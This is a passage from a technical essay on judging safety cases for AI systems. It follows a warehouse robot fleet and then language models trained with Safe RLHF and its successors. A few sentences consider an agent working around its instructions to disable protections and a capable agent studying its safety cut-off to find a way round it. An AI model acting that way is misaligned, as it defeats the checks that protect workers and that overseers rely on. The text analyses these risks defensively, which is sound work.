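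A person may leave the circle by stepping away from the robot, which isn't a breach. But if the supplier wants to use the circles to meet the fleet's target directly, $\alpha$ has to be 0.000005. The method then needs at least 199,999 recorded encounters, which the fleet would take five years to collect, and the radius is the largest error among them. This number of encounters is about a third of the 600,000 from the zero-failure bound only because the guarantee also averages over lucky and unlucky collections, so it doesn't give 95% confidence in the collection that the supplier actually has.

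### What a software update does to the evidence

The zero-failure bound assumes that the system doesn't change, so strictly, the count restarts at zero after every update. If the supplier updates the policy every month, each version meets about 3,300 people, and a month without a breach supports a breach probability of at most 0.0009, which is 180 times the target. The fleet could run for 15 years without a breach and still not have enough evidence that any one version meets the target.

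Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would weaken the statistics. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far. The company assesses the safety of a new release separately, through its approval process. The release that drove past school buses covered roughly 16 million miles. Even without a single death, that mileage would only support the claim that the release's death rate was below about 17 times RAND's figure for human drivers.

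Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence from an old version can carry over to a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million clean miles that it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million. With 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the strong prior belief applied only to the old version. The same calculation covers a move to a new city or warehouse. If the assessor had a 1% doubt about an update after the fleet's 249,000 clean encounters, the fleet would need about 84,000 more, or two years' worth.

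After a breach, the supplier may offer to fix the fault and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a 1997 result by Bev Littlewood and David Wright, who found it more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. With the simple bound used here, which approach is stricter depends on when the breach happened. After a breach in encounter 100,000, the fleet would need 850,000 more encounters with the old record and 600,000 with a fresh start. If the breach came in encounter 500,000, the old record would require only 450,000 more, compared with the same 600,000 for a fresh start. The assessor can ask for whichever number is larger.

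Neither rule helps if the update creates a new hazard, as Waymo's did. But the supplier can use recorded encounters to check within hours whether a new detector misses people the old one found, and can repeat the staged tests with dummies in 200 hours. Recordings are less useful for testing a new driving policy, because people would have moved differently if the robot had. A supplier who wants to update every month should therefore plan to repeat the staged tests every month, or release less often if that is too expensive.

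## Combining both kinds of evidence in one safety case

Suppose the supplier has sent the assessor a hazard analysis, a braking proof, a verified policy and the results of thousands of staged encounters. Each covers a different part of the question of whether people can work beside the robots. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower claims until a test, a proof or a record can support each one.

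### An argument for the warehouse fleet

A short version for the fleet might look like this:

```
C1 People can work beside the fleet at tolerable risk
│  (this warehouse, these 50 robots, present floors and staffing)
├─ C2 The team has found the ways the fleet can hurt people
│     Evidence: HAZOP and STPA records
├─ C3 Robots that come too close cause at most 1 serious injury
│     per 10 million robot-hours
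│  ├─ C4 Each robot meets at most 0.2 people an hour, and at most
│  │     1 breach in 10 seriously injures someone
│  │     Evidence: site records, impact tests
│  └─ C5 Robots breach the distance in at most 1 encounter in 200,000
│     ├─ C6 A stop command reaches the brakes in time
│     │     Evidence: tests of the policy and of any separate stop
│     └─ C7 After a timely command, the robot stops short of the person
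│           Evidence: braking proof, brake tests
├─ C8 The risk from other hazards, such as blocked exits, is tolerable
│     Evidence: a similar argument for each
└─ C9 The claims above stay true while the fleet is in use
      Evidence: monitoring and re-approval plans
```

The braking proof supports only C7. If the supplier attaches it directly to C1, the assessor can point to the claims in between that have no evidence.

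The links between claims can fail too. A draft of ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), which covers AI in road vehicles, includes an example argument with "assurance claim points", where engineers justify an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For the fleet, one such point belongs at the step from C4 and C5 to C3. Suppose engineers measured the 1 in 10 figure by running a robot into a dummy at average speed. If most breaches happen at full speed, more than 1 in 10 will injure someone, so C3 doesn't follow even though the engineers ran the tests correctly.

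### Giving every assumption an owner

The proof under C7 shows that a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second stops within 0.86 metres, under several assumptions. For each one, somebody has to make it true, test it, or watch for the moment it stops being true:

| Assumption | Requirement | Test before use | Monitor in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared | Robots stay out of mopped aisles until the floor is dry | Full braking on every floor surface, loaded and empty | A hard stop by an empty robot at the start of each shift |
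| The brakes act within 0.2 seconds | No other software may delay or cancel a stop command | Timing from scanner to brakes with the computer under full load | A timer that stops the robot when a decision comes late |
| The robot moves at no more than 1.5 metres per second | A separate speed limiter | Runs down the steepest ramp with the heaviest load | A comparison of wheel speed with scanner readings |
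| The person stands still | The robot keeps 2 metres, which allows for someone walking towards it | Staged encounters with moving dummies | Records of how fast people approach |

The floor monitor has to use hard stops, because a gentle stop at 1 metre per second squared doesn't show whether the robot could have braked at 2. A test at the start of the shift also can't detect a later spill, so the site still needs the rule about wet aisles, or the longer stopping distance of 1.43 metres wherever nobody has checked the floor.

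If nobody can enforce, test or monitor an assumption, it has to become a limit on use. For example, if nobody has tested the scanner with small children, the site can't hold a family open day while the robots are running. The same applies to the assumptions behind statistical evidence. A detector's measured miss rate may assume that 1% of people carry tall boxes, so someone should check what share of people carry them in December.

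### Two places to put the requirement

The designers can meet C6 by relying either on the learned policy to keep its distance or on a conventional protective stop with its own sensor and a short program that engineers can inspect. Engineers call the second arrangement run-time assurance because a simple function checks the complex one while it operates and takes over when necessary.

Suppose for the moment that the brakes never fail, and that the policy would breach the distance on 1 encounter in 100 if nothing intervened. To meet the fleet's target, the stop may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000:

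$$0.01 \times \frac{1}{2000} = 5\times10^{-6}$$

| | The policy carries the requirement | A conventional stop carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches the policy may attempt | 1 in 200,000 encounters | 1 in 100 encounters |
| Failures of the stop | No stop fitted | 1 in 2,000 demands |
| Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | 600,000 encounters | 300 encounters and 6,000 demands |
| Time with 50 robots and one trial a minute | 200 hours | About 2 hours |
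| What reviewers can inspect | A network's weights | A short program |

Even the improved brakes use up part of the target, which tightens the limit for the stop to 1 demand in 2,500.

Run-time assurance is usually the better choice for a warehouse. The main guidance on such designs is ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) also issued as an Indian standard. The report favours an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on better AI. It describes three options: a conventional back-up that takes over, a supervisor that restricts the AI to permitted actions, and several AI components that vote.

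This stop would intervene about 400 times a year across the fleet, each time with some risk to the load. TR 5469 also warns that a supervisor with overly simple limits can leave the AI doing little more than following those limits. For example, if the stop acts at 2 metres and the aisle is 3 metres wide, no policy could learn to pass a picker.

The designers should also ask whether they need to rely so heavily on either design. IEC 61508 gives inherently safe design priority over protective devices. If separate aisles halved the number of encounters, the target would allow twice the breach probability per encounter. Lighter, slower robots would cause fewer serious injuries when a breach happened.

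### A fault that blinds both

The calculation for the stop assumes that it fails independently of the policy. Of the 400 breaches a year that the policy attempts, suppose 1%, or 4, come from a sensor fault that also blinds the stop. The stop can't prevent any of these, so the breach probability is at least

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 10^{-4}$$

per encounter, which is 20 times the target. The stop's ordinary failures add another 0.2 breaches a year.

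Making the stop more reliable in other respects wouldn't prevent those 4 breaches. Even if it never failed for any other reason, shared faults would have to cause no more than 1 in 2,000 of the policy's attempted breaches. To show this by counting, the supplier would need to observe about 6,000 attempted breaches without a shared fault, which would take the fleet 15 years.

Engineers therefore have to design for independence. They could give the stop its own power supply and computer, and a radar instead of a second laser scanner. A sensor that detects a dirty window or a lost signal should stop the robot by itself. Engineers can then try to make both systems fail at once by covering the windows, cutting the power, spraying water and dressing a dummy in black. These tests are quick, but they cover only the causes somebody has thought of, so the hazard analysis has to list those causes.

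TR 5469 recommends diversity in teams, training data, labelling rules, hardware and sensors, among other things. For the fleet, different sensors probably matter most, because networks built by different teams on different data still can't detect a leg that returns no laser light. The report describes separately trained networks as unlikely to make errors on the same cases, but Knight and Leveson's experiment with independently written programs is a good reason to measure this instead of assuming it. TR 5469 also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common causes of failure, though a simulator contains only the causes its programmers modelled.

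### When stopping is no fallback

A protective stop works only if stopping is safe. *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) discusses a system that can't always stop safely, a learned policy that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chooses one of five dose ranges for intravenous fluids and one of five for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Suddenly withdrawing a vasopressor can make a patient's blood pressure collapse, so the system can't just switch off when its recommendation is uncertain.

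They used the policy to illustrate a three-layer model, which McDermid and Jia call an "AI sandwich". In the top layer, safety engineers and doctors identify hazards, derive requirements and assemble the safety case. In the middle layer, machine learning developers train a model to meet those requirements and supply evidence that it does. The bottom layer is ordinary good practice for critical software, such as coding rules and programs that check code for errors.

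The top layer covered one hazard, a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. A change counted as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute from one treatment step to the next. When applied to hospital records, the original policy recommended such a change for 35% of patients, while clinicians had made one for 2.6%.

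McDermid and Jia used the hazard to find two flaws in the middle layer. The policy did not receive the change from the previous dose as an input, so it could not reliably learn to avoid jumps. The York vehicle's policy had a similar gap. Training also did not penalise large changes. After McDermid and Jia corrected both flaws, the share of patients with a sudden change fell to 7.87%.

For the bottom layer, the program's Python code was run through Pylint, an automatic checker. A clean result rules out some programming errors that could corrupt a recommendation, but it provides no evidence about the doses the network has learned to recommend.

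The example shows how an engineer's question about harm can lead to a specific repair in a learned policy. The result is weaker as evidence for a safety case. The requirement was to bring large dose changes "closer to clinician policy", and almost any improvement would satisfy that. The final rate of large changes is still three times the clinicians' rate. It also counts only recommended changes, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

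A conventional limit on each dose change would have reduced the rate to zero. But clinicians sometimes make changes above such a limit, perhaps for good reason, and a strict limit could delay urgent treatment. The designers could instead have a doctor confirm every large change. TR 5469 warns about relying on people in this way, giving the example of a driver who doesn't know about black ice and takes control because the automated car seems to be driving too carefully.

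### Two communities, two ways of working

McDermid and Jia developed their model because safety engineers and AI researchers had little influence on each other. Safety standards often allow one unsafe failure in 10 million operating hours, whereas machine learning developers are often content with error rates of a few percent. At a 1% error rate, a warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second would make 360 wrong ones an hour. McDermid and Jia point out that the safety standard applies to a whole system and the error rate to an algorithm, so redundancy can sometimes make the system safe enough despite the algorithm's errors. The protective stop provides this redundancy for the fleet, provided it fails independently of the algorithm.

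They are less sure that safety integrity levels can work for learned components, because there is no obvious way to rank training methods by how much they reduce risk.

The two communities also organise their work differently. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the traditional V-model, in which engineers begin with requirements and check each stage of the design against them, because errors found late cost far more to fix. Machine learning developers often start with data and, as McDermid and Jia note, may build a new version every day. The National Academies report defines safety by tolerable risk, as Guide 51 does, and says it is a common misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. It cites commercial jets as an example of what safety engineering has achieved. At the 2022 fatality risk, a person could fly every day for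 about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The report also notes that a safety case depends on the system operating in conditions similar to those its designers considered. This is harder to ensure when the designers know those conditions mainly through a training set.

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, tried to measure how much attention researchers paid to the problem. They searched 16 conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers, some of which fell into more than one group:

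| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Using machine learning in safety-critical systems | 38 |
| The safety of systems with learned components | 36 |
| Using machine learning to analyse safety | 74 |

The first two numbers are almost equal. The researchers had expected far more work on using machine learning than on its safety. They suspected that many papers on using machine learning never mentioned safety, so they also searched two vehicle conferences for machine learning terms alone. One had no papers on the safety of learned components in six years, and the other had a couple.

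The 140 papers include Berkenkamp and colleagues' work on balancing a pendulum, in which "safe" means stable, and a paper on a safety case for reinforcement learning. A search for "safety" in titles finds both kinds, so the near-equal totals probably overstate how much researchers had studied harm from learned components.

### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by how developers use it and by how well existing methods can deal with it. The most demanding use is a safety function in which the AI makes decisions automatically, such as a policy that must keep the distance by itself. A lower level covers AI outside the safety function that still affects it, for example by changing how often a protective function has to act. The fleet's policy would fit there if the robots had a conventional stop. Twice as many attempted breaches would still double the risk, so a supplier can't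 use the lower level to argue that the policy needs no requirement.

The second part of the scheme has three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods reduces the risk enough for Class III. One product can contain parts in different classes. The library code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III.

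ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) extends ISO 26262 to AI malfunctions and ISO 21448 to AI insufficiencies. It calls for an assurance argument for each project, on the grounds that AI varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would suit every product. It expressly leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle level, so an argument that follows it can show that a pedestrian detector meets its requirements, but the requirements themselves need separate evidence. AMLAS has the same limit. ISO published the document in December 2024 and now lists it as due for revision.

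UL 4600, a 2020 US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product. McDermid and Jia noted that year that emerging standards such as UL 4600 generally set requirements around the learned components but don't make clear what evidence would satisfy them. A supplier who cites UL 4600 should therefore show the argument itself, because readers can't tell from the citation what evidence supports each claim.

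TR 5469 describes methods without making them mandatory. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to contain requirements and keeps the title *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to the British standards body BSI, experts on AI and on functional safety are writing it in a joint working group. Part 1, which the German standards body DIN lists under *Artificial intelligence*, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect people from an AI system, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. An assessor who reads "complies with TS 22440" should ask which part and which draft the supplier used.

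Some drafters also want numerical targets. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) reports on a new automotive project led jointly by Chinese and US experts. Li Bo, one of the researchers involved, cites a limit for automated driving of one failure per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would divide among the AI subsystems. German experts are also following a project listed as DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, which began in June 2026.

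A target of this kind is useful only if the standard defines a failure and its consequences. At 25 miles per hour, one failure per 10,000 hours is one every 250,000 miles. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have had an injury crash about every 263,000 miles on the same roads. If every permitted failure injured someone, the cars would have slightly more injury crashes than human drivers, but if only 1 in 100 did, they would have far fewer.

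### Monitoring the fleet and retraining the policy

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outlined a safety case for a system that continues to learn while in use. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, with definitions of "acceptably safe", the system and its environment. They support it with four claims:

- The present configuration is safe.
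- When the system changes its behaviour in response to rewards, it does not introduce new hazardous behaviour.
- If it can't change safely, it can move safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The second claim is the hardest to support, and Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for it to later work. Every update on the warehouse floor would produce a new policy, and if that policy had to keep the distance by itself, each version would need 600,000 clean encounters. A simpler solution is the example classification in TR 5469, which allows learning in use only for AI that has no influence on a safety function. A policy that triggers the protective stop has such an influence, so the supplier would train it offline and freeze it before delivery.

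The fourth claim also needs more attention than the term "fail-safe" suggests. For the fleet, it depends on the requirement on where robots may stop and on someone being responsible for moving them.

A frozen policy still needs monitoring, because the warehouse changes around it. Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from leading ones, which warn of accidents before they happen. The fleet's target is one breach every five years, so counting breaches would reveal a problem far too late. The protective stop activates about 33 times a month. If staff investigate every month with more than 50 activations, chance alone would cause an investigation about once in 30 years. If the policy became twice as bad, staff would almost certainly notice in the first month.

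This count misses any fault that blinds both the policy and the stop, because the stop doesn't act and nothing is logged. The site therefore needs another source, such as overhead cameras, to find close passes that the robots did not record. It should also investigate any unexplained fall in activations, which could mean that the policy has improved or that the stop's sensor has become worse.

When the monitoring reveals a problem, the supplier will often want to retrain the policy. The introduction to ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains the difficulty: with continuous improvement, the behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. ISO/PAS 8800 accordingly has sections on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument and on retraining, revalidating, re-approving and redeploying the AI. The safety case can help here, because it shows which claims a change affects:

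| Change | What the assessor needs to check again |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy | How often the stop has to act, and at what speeds and angles robots approach people |
| New scanner | Missed people, reaction time and faults shared with the stop |
| New chip or software library | Reaction time, and any proof that assumed the old arithmetic |
| Busier shifts | Encounters per hour, and therefore the permitted breach probability |
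| New floor coating | Braking distance |
| New warehouse | The whole argument, starting with the hazards |

With a conventional stop, the supplier has to re-examine much less of the safety argument after retraining the policy. Using all 50 robots, it could repeat the 300 staged encounters in 6 minutes and the 6,000 demands on the stop in another two hours. The stop needs new tests if, for example, the retrained policy takes corners faster and the stop detects people later. This makes monthly updates practical, whereas a policy that had to meet the whole requirement alone would need 200 hours of staged tests each time.

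The supplier also has to check how the new policy interacts with unchanged functions, because tests of the policy alone could miss a problem like Waymo's with school buses. Before each release, the assessor should therefore ask the supplier to rerun every scenario in the hazard analysis, including those that seem unrelated to the update.

### Recurring errors

An assessor can use this list when reading a safety case for a system with a learned component:

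| Error | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| The supplier uses a proof about one component to support a claim about the whole system | The claims in between, with evidence for each |
| A theorem's assumptions appear only in an appendix | A requirement, test, monitor or limit on use for each one |
| The argument mixes rates per decision, mission, encounter and hour | One calculation in a single unit, ending in injuries a year |
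| The supplier presents 95% confidence as 95% reliability | The failure rate and the confidence as separate numbers |
| An average supports a requirement that limits every mission | The number of missions that exceeded the limit |
| Engineers multiply two failure rates without evidence of independence | A list of shared causes and a test for each |
| The requirement asks only for an improvement | A limit that follows from the tolerable risk |
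| A certificate for the computer or the code stands in for evidence about the network | Tests of the trained network in the conditions of use |
| The safety case cites a component standard as proof that the hazards are under control | The hazard analysis for the whole product |
| The tests used an earlier version | A list of changes and the claims that each one reopens |
| The site treats a quiet monitor as good news | A regular test that the monitor can still detect a fault |

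## Judging a claim that a general-purpose AI model is safe

Suppose the supplier also offers the warehouse a language model, which the brochure also calls "safe". Pickers can ask it questions on their handsets, and supervisors can use it as an agent, meaning it can send commands to other software, for example to assign robots to aisles. For the robot's policy, the assessor could at least list the ways a moving robot hurts people, but the language model has no fixed job. Other customers may use it to write advertisements or summarise medical records, and its developer did not know about the warehouse when training it.

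### Safe RLHF and its learned cost

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, the most helpful answer is also the most harmful.

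Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two aims. Their annotators ranked answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness independently, and labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model $C$ learned from the harmlessness rankings and the labels. A positive cost means a harmful answer and a negative cost a harmless one. Ideally, every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$ would satisfy $C(y,x) \le 0$. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

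$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \ \le\ 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. Training uses the same Lagrangian method as for robots.

Limiting the average cost instead of the cost of each answer weakens the constraint more in Safe RLHF than it did for the robot. The robot's cost was never negative, so a low average also limited how often anything went wrong. In Safe RLHF, harmless answers have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −5 each and 10 have a cost of +40 each, the average is −0.5. The model meets the limit with $d = 0$, although one answer in ten is harmful.

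The cost doesn't measure severity either. The difference between two answers' costs determines the predicted probability that an annotator finds the first one more harmful:

$$P(y_1 \text{ more harmful than } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C(y_1,x)-C(y_2,x))}}$$

A difference of 2 between two responses' cost scores means an 88% predicted chance that a rater will judge the higher-scoring one worse. If nearly everyone agrees that a mild insult is worse than a polite refusal, the cost model may therefore score the insult as far above the refusal as it scores instructions for a bomb.

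The method worked by the study's own measure. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Many of the evaluation prompts were written to provoke harmful answers, so 2.45% is not the rate in ordinary use. The annotators' agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%, and the unified cost model classified 85.83% of its test answers correctly. Dai and colleagues studied only single questions and answers, so their results don't apply to a user who obtains dangerous instructions over several innocent-looking turns.

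### What later work has changed

The constraint is still usually placed on the average. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the standard objective for constrained RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off between reward and cost from training to when the model answers.

One improvement is to test whether the average cost is below the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that trains on some prompts and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence limit on the average cost. If this is too high, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of a model. The user chooses $\delta$, the highest acceptable probability of getting a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. With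 $\delta$ set to 0.1, the researchers found no such model in 30 trials. By the zero-failure bound, 30 trials without a failure are just enough to support a failure probability of at most 10%.

The printed algorithm contains an error, and an assessor should check whether the code has the same one. The algorithm compares the average cost with zero instead of the user's chosen threshold, so with a threshold of −9 it would accept a model whose average cost is −1. The guarantee limits only the average learned cost, and it assumes that prompts in use resemble those in training. The researchers acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

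In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), the constraint covers the whole range of costs. In effect, it sorts the answers of an old and a new model by cost and compares them rank by rank. Ideally, the new model's answer has a lower cost at every rank. The algorithm averages the improvements over all ranks, counting any rank where the new model is worse as zero, and requires an average of at least 10. A model that improved by 11 on 99% of ranks would score 10.89 and pass, however much worse its most harmful 1% became. The paper reports that such reversals typically shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint doesn't prevent them. Giving more weight to the most harmful answers makes them less likely.

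*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) returns to limits on individual cases. The model must refuse each harmful training prompt with at least a stated probability, and each harmless one with at most a stated probability. Every training example has its own penalty weight, so easy prompts can't compensate for a difficult one. Because some limits may be impossible to meet, the method can relax them in exchange for a penalty. In tests on small models, it reduced the worst violations without eliminating them. Limits on individual prompts are much closer to what an assessor wants, but meeting them in training doesn't guarantee anything about a new prompt.

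### Reading a 2026 evaluation

The evaluation in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* illustrates how much a percentage of "safe" answers can leave open. The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion parameters by several methods and gave it test prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people have annotated for harm. They then counted the answers that the cost model scored as safe:

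| Training method | Answers scored as safe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| New method, all ranks weighted equally | 92% |
| New method, weight near a single rank | 88% |
| New method, weight on the most harmful answers | 97% |

The best version's answers were scored as more harmful on average than Safe RLHF's, but its worst answers were scored as less harmful than Safe RLHF's worst. Someone who compared only averages would have chosen Safe RLHF.

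The cost model that scored these answers had also supplied the training signal. If it scores some kind of harmful answer as harmless, training can encourage such answers and the evaluation will count them as safe. The researchers therefore also used an independent judge, the language model GPT-4o-mini, on prompts from HarmBench, a set of deliberately harmful requests. The judge rated the best version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons, more harmful in 24.9%, and tied in the rest. This lead is smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison also doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable, because the less harmful of two answers can still be harmful.

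To get from these results to a risk, the assessor needs several things that the evaluation wasn't designed to supply:

| Part of the risk | What the evaluation contains | What the warehouse needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Answers with a positive cost | What someone might do after reading the answer |
| Exposure | A fixed set of test prompts | How often staff ask such questions |
| Severity | One count for each harmful answer | The injury that could follow |
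| Avoidance | Nothing | Whether anyone checks the answer first |

Suppose pickers ask the model 100,000 questions a year, and 100 of these are about whether they may approach a robot that has stopped. If the model wrongly answers yes to 3% of those 100, and 1 wrong answer in 10 leads to a serious injury, the model causes 0.3 serious injuries a year. That is 15 times the fleet's target for robots that come too close. The best model in the table had 3% unsafe answers, but the assessor can't use that figure here because the test prompts were about other things. An annotator who knows nothing about the robot would also probably label "Yes, you can walk up to it" as safe, because the sentence is polite.

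### Alignment as a system requirement

Developers often support a claim of safety with evidence of alignment, meaning that a model's goals and behaviour match human values or intentions. Khlaaf argues that this confuses safety with a system requirement, which expresses what stakeholders want a system to do. Alignment is a system requirement because it concerns what people want, whereas safety concerns the harm that can result from a system, even when it does exactly what people wanted.

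In Khlaaf's example from automated driving, the system requirement is that the car moves into the correct lane for its next turn. The associated safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement every time while violating the second by cutting in front of other road users.

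The warehouse agent could cause harm in the same way. A supervisor asks it to get the late orders out by six, and it sends most of the robots to the busiest aisle. It has understood the request and carried it out honestly. But if each robot now encounters people twice as often, the expected number of serious injuries doubles, even though no robot has become less reliable.

Khlaaf argues that even a system with good intentions needs a risk assessment, because complex systems cause harm that their designers did not foresee. A well-aligned agent may care about the pickers and still not know that a delivery has blocked the other aisle.

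I would not follow Khlaaf in keeping alignment out of safety altogether.

An agent that works around its instructions could disable the protections that the safety case relies on. Evidence of alignment therefore supports a claim about one cause of harm, but it can't by itself support the top claim that the model is safe.

### An operational design domain for a language model

Khlaaf also argues that the risk of a general-purpose model is "intractable" to evaluate, because the model has too many applications, each with its own hazards. Engineers assess an automated car for an operational design domain, such as motorways in clear weather, and don't assume that the result applies to city streets in snow. A general-purpose model has no such domain. Similarly, aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

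The remedy is to define a domain for each intended use and search it for hazards. Khlaaf proposes five categories, which the warehouse might fill in like this:

| Category | Entry for the handset assistant | A hazard it brings up |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Finding stock in this warehouse | Someone asks about a stopped robot instead |
| Users | Trained pickers, including temporary staff | A new picker trusts a wrong answer |
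| Vector (how the system affects people) | Text on a handset, no access to dispatch | A picker reads the screen while crossing an aisle |
| Protected characteristics | Staff with different first languages | The assistant misunderstands a question in Polish |
| Assets | Stock, robots and staff records | The assistant reveals a colleague's medical note |

Analysts then look at how the entries combine. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier is trained on too few images of darker skin. The entries for health care, patients, training data and race combine to lead directly to the hazard of missed cancers.

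Stating a model's domain doesn't stop people from using it outside that domain. Suppose the site adds a filter to send questions about robots to a supervisor, and the filter misses 1 in 50. Then 2 of the 100 questions a year reach the model, and the expected number of serious injuries falls from 0.3 to 0.006 a year. As with the robot's cut-off, this assumes that the filter and the model fail independently. An oddly worded question could easily get past the filter and also confuse the model.

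The method specifies which numbers to look for, but not how to get them. Khlaaf treats estimating likelihood as out of scope and describes it as an open problem for learned systems.

Developers may reasonably reply that they can assess some dangers before anyone has chosen a use. They can test, for instance, whether a model gives workable instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A chemical company similarly labels a solvent as flammable without knowing who will buy it. In Guide 51's terms, the label identifies a hazard, and the buyer still has to assess the risk of a fire.

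A negative result could be even more useful, because a model that can't help make the chemical can't do so for any user or in any setting. But testers can show only that they failed to get the instructions out of it. A more persistent user might succeed, and a customer might later add training or tools that supply the missing ability. Testers therefore need to describe how hard they tried and repeat the test after such changes. A negative result also doesn't help with the stopped robot, where the danger comes from a simple yes.

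### Dobbe on the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts published in January 2025, defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Its examples of harm are giving users dangerous information, being open to malicious use, and having damaging malfunctions in high-stakes settings. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) objects that this definition treats safety mainly as the reliability of a model, which engineers can measure without examining the rest of the system.

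Dobbe applies Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI. A highly accurate face-recognition system can do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe therefore says that RLHF may make a model more reliable but can't justify a claim that the model is safe. Engineers have to derive the model's requirements from the safety requirements of the whole system, including its users and procedures.

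The criticism is fair about the report's emphasis but less fair about its full content. The report's definition goes beyond reliability to include misuse and high-stakes settings, and Dobbe grants that this leaves room for a broader view. The report also recommends system safety methods and notes that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. Dobbe complains that the executive summary doesn't mention the need for these methods.

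Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and suggests that many safety-critical applications should use simpler, specialised models. This is sensible advice for the handsets, since a searchable list of stock locations can't produce an instruction to approach a robot. The oxymoron claim is harder to defend as a general verdict. If a claim of safety means nothing without a context, so does a claim that general-purpose models are fundamentally unsafe. For example, a general-purpose model used only to suggest names for the staff newsletter poses very little risk.

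### What safety engineering may leave out

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) agree with Khlaaf and Dobbe that AI safety should be about harm, and define the field as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from biased decisions to catastrophes. But they reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. If engineering methods defined the field, it would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, philosophical work on alignment, and proposals to license models by the computing power used to train them. Funders and governments might then neglect this work even where it would reduce harm most.

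They also argue, most importantly for an assessor, that harm from autonomous agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Unlike a worn brake, a capable agent might study the cut-off and look for a way round it. The agent and its monitor could then be far more likely to fail together than any test of ordinary faults suggests. Security engineers are used to intelligent opponents, but they usually expect them to come from outside the system.

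The rest of the argument depends on how narrowly one defines engineering. System safety, as Leveson describes it, includes management, law and political processes, so it can include licensing rules. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which research belongs to a field, while the assessor has to decide whether one product may go into service. A philosopher's argument about power-seeking can add a hazard to the assessor's list, but the supplier still has to show that the risk from it is tolerable.

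### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a three-part approach that combines the two senses of "safe". A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

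Most behavioural guarantees concern a robot's position or a network's output. Here the specification can mention the harm itself. For the warehouse, the aim might be

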